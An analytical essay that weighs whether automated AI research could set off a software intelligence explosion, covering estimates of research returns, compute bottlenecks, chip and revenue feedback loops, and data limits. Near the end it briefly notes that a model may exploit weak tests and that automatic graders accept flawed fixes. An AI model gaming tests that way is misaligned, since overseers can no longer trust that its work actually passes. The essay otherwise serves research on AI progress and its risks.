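An intelligence explosion doesn't require r to stay above 1 forever. Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis needs to hold only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is ten times as fast once software is about 370 times better than at the start. With λ = 0.60 and β = 0.43, software would have to be about 760,000 times better to reach the same speed. A weak acceleration is therefore slower and needs far more room for improvement, so it is more likely to reach the limit of possible improvements before it becomes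 dramatic.

Thorstad is considering machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a larger change than a tenfold pace and would probably require the acceleration to last even longer. He warns against assuming it would last that long, using the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, researchers fitted the trend with the same kind of accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

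## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

Most estimates of r for AI software are above 1, the threshold for a fully automated feedback loop to accelerate. But the data are limited, and reasonable corrections can put r above or below 1. People still lead AI research today, and one rough calculation puts the current loop at a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

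### Counting doublings

For a period of steady growth, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate r by dividing one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a field's software becomes three times as efficient every year while its research effort doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If research effort also triples, r is 1.

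This shortcut can be inaccurate when growth isn't steady. If research effort starts to grow faster, progress takes time to catch up, and the ratio is too low until it does. The smaller λ is, the longer this takes. To estimate λ and β themselves, researchers need to know software quality on at least four dates, and on more if progress is uneven. For most branches of AI, they have only an average growth rate over several years, so they start with a broad range of plausible values for λ and β and use that rate to narrow it. This leaves a wide margin of error.

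### From crops to chess engines

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across the American economy. They roughly estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. They measured results by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the beginning. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives an r of 0.32 from this work and 0.25 from a re-analysis. An r of 0.32 means that doubling research effort raises productivity by only a quarter.

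The same team's data imply an r of about 5 for computer chips, even though research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8% a year) than for crops such as corn and wheat (about 5% a year).

Other kinds of software are a closer comparison for AI research. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each improvement adds to its playing strength. They converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value above 1 is possible but unlikely.

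For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. All four central estimates are above 1, though none by a statistically significant margin. Forethought lists them in its review of the evidence:

| Kind of software | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
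| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Running time | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing used for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed in training | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (for logic problems) | Running time | 3.5 |

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because the data are best. But chess engines are less like frontier AI than computer vision is, and even the chess data miss some relevant research. Stockfish's biggest jump came in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, and counting Stockfish tests leaves out the work that made neural networks practical.

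Erdil and colleagues also found that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Effort surely matters, but the data are often too weak to show how much.

### Two answers for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured effort by the number of published papers and progress mainly by training efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1. Chan and colleagues averaged these results for their example in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half.

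Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, its spending on computing grew by 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), its staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold), and the training efficiency of language models by 1.1 (threefold). They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it made up about two thirds of research spending. These inputs give

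growth of research effort = 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

So r for language models is either 1.9 or just under 1, depending on what counts as effort.

Both measures miss some relevant research. OpenAI learns from academic work, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than its own. Including that work would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. But ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the largest scale. The count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip parts of the network and came largely from computer vision research.

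Forethought's early 2025 review started with Epoch AI's estimates and added a much rougher one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought's best guess for AI was between 1 and 4, but it lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop on fixed hardware.

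These studies are not independent of one another. Davidson and Houlden (2025) note that their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Forethought's review both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who used Erdil and colleagues' statistical method. Several publications give an r above 1, but they largely repeat one body of work.

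### Which way the errors point

The best-documented problem makes r look too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that better algorithms helped much more at large scale than at small. Cunningham and colleagues report that pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 at small scale.

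Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps up with them. An automated laboratory could then invent better algorithms but gain nothing from them until it had more chips. They suggest the real situation may be less severe. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

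A fixed stock of chips also limits experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut the effective r to a third of its value, which would put all their central estimates below 1. This correction depends on how well extra labour can substitute for experiments, and the evidence on this is inconclusive.

Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning and better tools for agents, which makes r look too low. Forethought thinks that including such gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and it allows up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. It judged the size of these adjustments rather than measuring it. Estimates that include these gains should also count the people who produced them, so r would rise by less than the measured progress.

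Counting researchers can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose a new speciality grows from 10 people to 80, which is three doublings, while the wider field it draws on doubles once. For the same progress, r is three times as high if we count the wider field instead of the speciality. Spending is no more reliable, because a company that doubles its budget may bid up salaries or hire less productive people. Its research effort then grows by less than its budget, so the estimate of r is too low.

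Most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running models. Chan and colleagues think running costs may be falling faster than training costs, but nobody has measured how much research effort it takes to reduce running costs. It is therefore unclear whether these estimates are too high or too low.

Even a perfect estimate of r would be a less reliable guide to a fully automated laboratory than to the past. Economists developed the growth equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research labour many times almost at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come before others. The equation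 omits these limits, so it can greatly overestimate the first burst of progress.

The dependence on growing compute seems the most serious of these errors for a loop that has to run on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's lower range, 0.5 to 2, is therefore a better guide than the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, and it leaves open whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

### The loop before full automation

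An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to software quality. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also applies while people do part of the work:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency when research effort rises by 1%. The other steps in the feedback loop are measured the same way. Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model is then more capable and adds to the laboratory's research effort, which makes the algorithms more efficient again. If this second gain is more than 1%, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

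To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, companies' staff and their computing power have each roughly tripled every year. Data on past models show that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each additional point of ability then has to raise research effort by at least

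1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. The productivity gain is then (log 4) / 16, or about 9% per point. With r at 1, the three terms multiply to 0.56.

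### How far the verdict moves

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The percentages are logarithmic, so the larger ones would be higher as ordinary percentages.

| Assumption | r | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Product (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1.00 | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
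| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold | 2.10 | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 1.58 | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| AI has doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it | 1.00 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

Only tenfold growth in efficiency raises the product above 1. Cunningham and colleagues take that figure from Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and it covers all stages of training, not just pretraining. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold in recent years. If it grew more than about 3.7-fold, the product would fall below 1 again even with tenfold efficiency gains. Growth that fast is plausible, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown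 100-fold in six months.

The last row may be more realistic than the original calculation because, if experiments matter as much as people's work, a fourfold gain in that work only doubles research effort. Also, Anthropic's staff were rating Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. From older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer, they infer that one more point of ability is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be at least half. Companies don't publish this figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think they still spend little on running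 AI compared with staff and experiments.

The same figures are more favourable to the loop after full automation. If AI labour were the only input to research, 1% more efficiency would add roughly 1% to 2% to research effort. Chan and colleagues' assumption that the two grow in proportion would then be at the low end of that range. But the data come from an earlier generation of models, and an experiment by METR suggests that today's agents use extra resources less well than people do. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they made cheap gains at first but almost stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly.

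### Is the gain per point rising?

The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, but whether progress is accelerating now depends on the most recent ones. If the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, the next eight must have raised productivity from 1.2 to 4 times its original level. That is a gain of about 15% per point, almost exactly the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to anyone writing code. Anthropic's staff later reported a productivity gain of roughly twelvefold, up from fourfold. If that rise is real and the index rose by seven points or fewer in the meantime, the gain grew by more than 15% per point, though this again counts only people's work.

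Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They do seem to be moving toward it, but it is hard to say how close they are because the threshold ranges from 7% to 42% in the table. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

A laboratory could also cross the threshold only briefly. AI helps more with some parts of training than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing, overall efficiency only doubles. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process.

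To measure the gain per point, a company could compare research teams that use different models. With models only one point apart, it would have to detect a 15% difference in research productivity, which ordinary differences between teams could easily hide. With models seven points apart, the team with the better model would have to be almost three times as productive to meet the condition.

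## Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI that makes its own software more efficient can run more copies of itself, but only on the chips it already has. Research also needs chips for experiments, because theory rarely shows in advance whether a new training method will work. A laboratory that automated its research could therefore have millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

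One answer is that a shortage of computing power would only limit how fast research can go. AI researchers could learn to use every chip as well as possible, and research would then continue at a fast, steady pace. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once the laboratory is making full use of its chips, it can't run more experiments per month, so progress slows however many AI researchers it has.

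The simple growth equation leaves out this problem because its only input is research effort. Some newer models also omit it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the other uses of computing power to later research.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, neither can replace the other, as when a taxi firm with one taxi hires a second driver. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, extra labour helps at first, but output approaches a fixed limit however much labour is added.

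Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both set to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight,

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose automation raises labour 100-fold while experiment compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
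|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

At 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.8, and the next tenfold increase adds very little.

Researchers at Epoch AI have used an estimate of 0.7, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. One possible way to reach that conclusion is to start from the table, where a value of 0.7 means research can never go more than about five times as fast as at the start. If each doubling of software quality also halves the pace, progress is back to its original speed by the time software is five times better.

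But estimates from manufacturing may not apply to AI research. Forethought points out that these studies typically cover cases in which the amount of labour per machine varies by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful.

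### What the companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Because some of these companies were founded late in that period, they had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year.

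Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will respond by using more computing per employee, and it will respond more strongly if computing is a good replacement for staff. So

log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

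If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies then use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

In the first version of the model, research depends on total research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, so a company whose training runs grow tenfold needs ten times the research compute to run as many experiments as before. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

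The same spending can give both answers, as an invented example shows. Over several years, wages stay the same, the price of computing falls by 90%, and the largest training runs grow 100-fold. A company's spending on research compute rises fivefold relative to its wage bill. If σ is calculated using the price of a unit of computing, the company has moved its budget towards something that became cheaper, and σ works out at 1.7. If it is calculated using the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which is now ten times higher, the company has moved its budget towards something that became more expensive, as companies do when they can't manage without it. σ then works out at 0.3.

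The two answers have very different consequences for the feedback loop. In the terms of the growth equation, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 2 when labour and compute have equal weight, and above 3 when compute has two thirds of the weight.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

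The central estimates of r for AI research, 1.2 to 1.9, meet only the first condition. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

### Why these data can't decide

The most important number in the study, how much compute each company uses for research, is an assumption. Companies don't publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. That version fits the data almost perfectly, but partly because the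 equation has training compute on one side and a fixed fraction of it on the other.

The other data are rough too. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations as well as researchers. Reliable wage data were available only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, so Whitfill and Wu filled many of the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess each company's mix of chips.

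They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That description fits the second version, where σ stays near or below zero, but the first version's estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold and implies a ceiling.

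Taking the size of training runs into account changes the estimate of σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if the first version is correct. This favours the second version, but both could be wrong. Neither covers a period when AI did much of the research, so even with perfect data we wouldn't know whether a laboratory with millions of AI researchers would work the same way.

An experiment inside a company could provide better evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Suppose one team has ten times the usual amount of AI labour but half the usual experiment compute. With equal weights, it should achieve about 5% less than an ordinary team if σ is 0.5, but more than twice as much if σ is 1, a difference that should be large enough to notice. But a project lasting a few weeks would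 not show whether its discoveries work in the largest training runs, which is the main point in dispute.

### Getting more from each experiment

Laboratories already avoid many large experiments by running small ones. Scaling laws, for example, let researchers estimate from small training runs how well a much larger model will predict text. If runs a thousandth of the full size are reliable enough, a laboratory can do a thousand useful experiments with the computing power needed for one full-size run.

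Learning more from small experiments would greatly raise the limit that computing power sets on progress, but only once. Whitfill and Wu show that making experiments more informative by any fixed factor leaves the conditions for acceleration unchanged. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a full training run's computing power. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better predictions, but note that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at increasingly large scales. The transformer, for example, helped much more in large models than in small ones.

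Experiments also need less computing power as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. If running AI also becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory has twice the AI labour as well, so its research output doubles even if neither labour nor experiments can replace the other. Acceleration would again require only that r is above 1, however low σ is. But if the computing power needed for each experiment fell more slowly than the computing power needed for AI labour, experiments would still slow the feedback loop.

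Sceptics reply that a laboratory needs to test ideas on models near the frontier. When training becomes more efficient, the laboratory can train a more capable frontier model with the same chips, so its test models must become more capable too. An experiment that took 1% of its chips before still takes 1%, and the laboratory can still run only 100 at a time. It could stop training more capable models for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more tests on models of today's ability. That would give it many more AI workers, but they would be no more intelligent than today's.

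Forethought replies that if a lack of experiments were a true bottleneck, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the extreme view that σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of AI researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have partly made up for the lost experiments. The leading companies may also have maintained their own number of experiments by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

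### Choosing experiments better, or doing without them

More AI labour could also improve the choice of experiments. AI researchers could think for longer before each test, design it more carefully and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Suppose nine out of ten runs fail, and AI can recognise each failure after a tenth of the planned time. The average run then uses only 19% of its planned compute, so the laboratory can do about five times as many runs. This gain is limited, because even if AI could avoid every failed run, the laboratory would get only ten times as many successes with the same compute.

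Choosing better ideas might matter more than choosing better runs. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. This is a guess from a very small group, but it addresses the effect of having better workers rather than more of them, which studies of factories leave out.

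Some advances need hardly any experiments. An AI agent can speed up a piece of code and check within minutes that it still gives the same results, or improve the tools around a finished model without retraining it. Forethought uses such cases to question the idea of a weakest link, arguing that AI research has several routes to progress and that an explosion needs only one that doesn't depend heavily on compute. This is reasonable if that route leads far enough. Code stops getting faster once there is no waste left to remove, and the laboratory then needs another route.

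After weighing these replies, Forethought puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. It suggests that the bottleneck would then matter little early on, when AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. But by its own formula, a thousand times the labour raises research output about 32 times if σ is 1 and only ten times if σ is 0.83. A shortage of compute could therefore slow the loop well before its late stages without stopping it.

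Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will produce an explosion despite limited compute. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in less than a year. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the estimate depends heavily on a judgement that research could go at least ten times as fast with today's chips. No experiment has yet tested that judgement, and a sceptic could reject it.

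### Growing the stock of chips

The leading companies' computing power has been roughly tripling every year, which raises any limit that a shortage of chips puts on research. If unlimited AI labour could at most double research output with today's chips, it could raise output to six times today's level with three times as many chips.

However, steady growth in the supply of chips doesn't make progress accelerate. It has gone on for years, and today's rate of progress already reflects it. Chips would add to an explosion only if AI made their supply grow at an increasing rate. Even the present rate may be hard to maintain. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. If an industry spent 1% of a country's output and tripled its spending every year, it would need more than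 the entire output within five years. Cunningham and colleagues name electrical power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

AI could loosen these limits in three ways.

AI could ease a shortage of computing power by designing better chips. Google's AlphaChip already helps with chip layout, and more capable AI could work on the whole design, the materials and the manufacturing process. Better chips would run more AI researchers and more experiments, which would help design the next chips. This loop also depends on new ideas, which get harder to find, although chip research has had high returns in the past. The main drawback is that new chips take time to manufacture.

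AI could also help produce more chips of the same design. Robots could work in chip factories, and later build factories, power stations and the machines inside them. This loop is unusual because it doesn't need a constant supply of new ideas. If machines can make everything that goes into more machines, doubling their number doubles how fast they can make more. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. They are less confident that automated research would do so on its own. But full automation is a demanding condition, because a single essential component that people still had to make would limit how fast production could grow.

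Revenue from AI could pay for more chips. A company with better AI attracts more customers, and it can spend the extra income on computing power or research. One company can get more chips quickly by renting those that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, but the whole industry can't. If chip factories are already working at capacity, more spending at first mostly raises prices, and the total supply grows only when new factories open.

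### How weak loops add up

None of these loops has to be strong enough on its own, because their strengths add up, as Cunningham and colleagues show.

Suppose r is 1, so progress accelerates only if each 1% improvement in software raises research effort by more than 1%. With σ at 1 and equal weights, 1% more AI labour raises effort by only 0.5%, so with the software loop alone, progress slows. Now suppose better AI also leads to better chips, which add 0.3%, and to higher revenue, which pays for another 0.4%. The total is 1.2%, and progress accelerates. If any one of the three loops were missing, the total would be at most 0.9% and progress would slow.

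*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in a model of the whole economy. Research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

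In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Infinity aside, the notable result is how little automation outside software is needed. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has achieved.

Davidson and colleagues also consider tasks that AI can't yet do and that hold back the rest. These tasks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will limit progress.

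### How long each loop takes

The calculation above adds the loops together as if they all worked at the same speed, but they don't.

| Loop | What the laboratory gains | What it has to wait for | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | More or better AI labour on the same chips | Experiments and training runs | Hours to months |
| Chip design | More computing from each new chip | Design, testing and manufacture | Usually years |
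| Chip production | More chips | New factories, power supplies and data centres | Years |
| Economic | Money for chips and research | Customers, then delivery of the chips | Months if chips are available, years if the industry has to expand |

In the example, the software loop contributes its 0.5% almost immediately, while much of the other 0.7% arrives years later. Full automation could therefore produce a burst of progress that fades as computing power for experiments runs short, followed by a second acceleration when the new chips arrive. A slowdown in the first year would not show that the feedback loop had failed.

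AI could shorten some of the waiting by speeding up chip testing or planning construction better. A company could also order new factories before it needed them, and investors who expected a shortage would have a strong reason to fund this. But concrete still has to set and machines have to arrive, so the hardware loops are unlikely to become as fast as the software loop. If software can't accelerate for long on existing chips, a compute shortage is more likely to stretch an intelligence explosion over several years than to prevent one.

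## Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips might improve only some of its AI's abilities. The feedback loop requires AI to get better at programming, running experiments and finding efficient algorithms, but not at treating patients or running a company. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that those other abilities wouldn't follow soon after, although it describes the expectation that they would as almost the default story of AI progress.

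### Narrow and broad abilities

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, only the "narrow" abilities that help improve algorithms feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate whatever happens to the "broad" abilities that matter elsewhere. How fast broad ability grows depends on the pass-through, the percentage it gains when efficiency rises by 1%:

growth of broad ability = pass-through × growth of algorithmic efficiency

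Suppose efficiency grows by 10% a month and the pass-through to broad ability is 0.5, so broad ability grows by 5% a month. If AI later doubles efficiency growth to 20% a month but the pass-through falls to 0.2, broad ability grows by only 4% a month. The AI that hospitals use, for example, would then improve slightly more slowly than before, despite the faster research.

Better algorithms could start adding less to AI's general abilities if AI already had what it needed to surpass people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them at other work. There is no sign of this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each tenfold increase in training compute has added roughly the same number of points over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that better algorithms have a similarly steady effect. But the index combines benchmark scores, so it can't show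 whether abilities that are hard to test are keeping up.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is too simple. A narrow acceleration would probably also extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and some benefits could spread further. For example, an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets AI systems learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. A system using that algorithm could learn a new job by doing it.

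### Growth spurts

Progress can also be uneven within AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 1 unit of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only from 2 units to 1.01. Most of that reduction comes from the first tenfold improvement, which brings the total down to 1.1. At the start, cutting the process's computing by 1% reduces the total by 0.5%, but by the end it reduces the total by only about 0.01%, so the period of rapid growth is over.

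A spurt can also end because a program is close to its maximum efficiency. If a program already runs at 50% of that maximum, research can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so a laboratory could have several spurts with slower periods between them.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) makes a similar distinction. AI can write fast code for a precisely specified experiment and easily check it against a slower version known to be correct, but checking a change to a full-sized training run takes expensive experiments. Redwood Research therefore expects that AI that excelled only at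 easily checked tasks would speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. If AI became vastly better than people at those tasks, though, it might find another way to make progress using only small experiments.

### When the text runs out

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are.

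A company can train on the same text several times, but the gains typically shrink after about four passes, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared this repetition with adding synthetic text. Two models with 8 billion weights each trained on 40 billion tokens, using the same 10 billion tokens of original documents. One went through the documents four times, while the other went through them once, with generated reasoning making up the remaining tokens. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly, while the second's kept improving, especially in mathematics.

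Synthetic text can therefore make the supply go further, but *Generating Pretraining Tokens* says that basing this text on real documents is essential. A model can work out more of what a chemistry paper implies, but it can't deduce the result of every experiment nobody has run. Ord adds that training data lack much of the information that is hard to put into words or depends on context.

Better algorithms can also help models learn more from each document. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work that greatly improved data efficiency by combining several models and using strong measures against overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. An automated laboratory could do this kind of research itself.

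Researchers disagree about how much AI would gain from faster research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one group argues that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, so data won't become a bottleneck. Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress actually comes from better data, through filtering and better training examples. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering gives a one-time boost, but that AI could help design a growing supply of practice problems for post-training.

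### Problems without an answer key

Post-training on problems that a computer can check doesn't depend on new human text. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check is accurate, takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once. It also helps if the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

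Computer-checked proofs meet all of these conditions except the last. A proposed drug meets few of them, because testing whether it works in patients takes years. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology might have to rely more on slow, noisy or costly feedback. AI research falls between the two, since an agent can quickly check a change in a small training run but not in the largest runs.

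Automatic checks can miss important qualities even in programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may exploit weak tests. Correct code can also be badly written. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepts on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs.

Reed's main objection is that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice, but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Code is an exception because the text is itself the product of the work. A model can learn to predict every word of a politician's biography without learning how to win an election, and learning more efficiently doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. AI researchers inside a data centre would have no real election to check their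 simulation against, and nobody knows what customers will buy until it is offered to them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that companies need to deploy their models widely to find their weaknesses and gather data to improve them.

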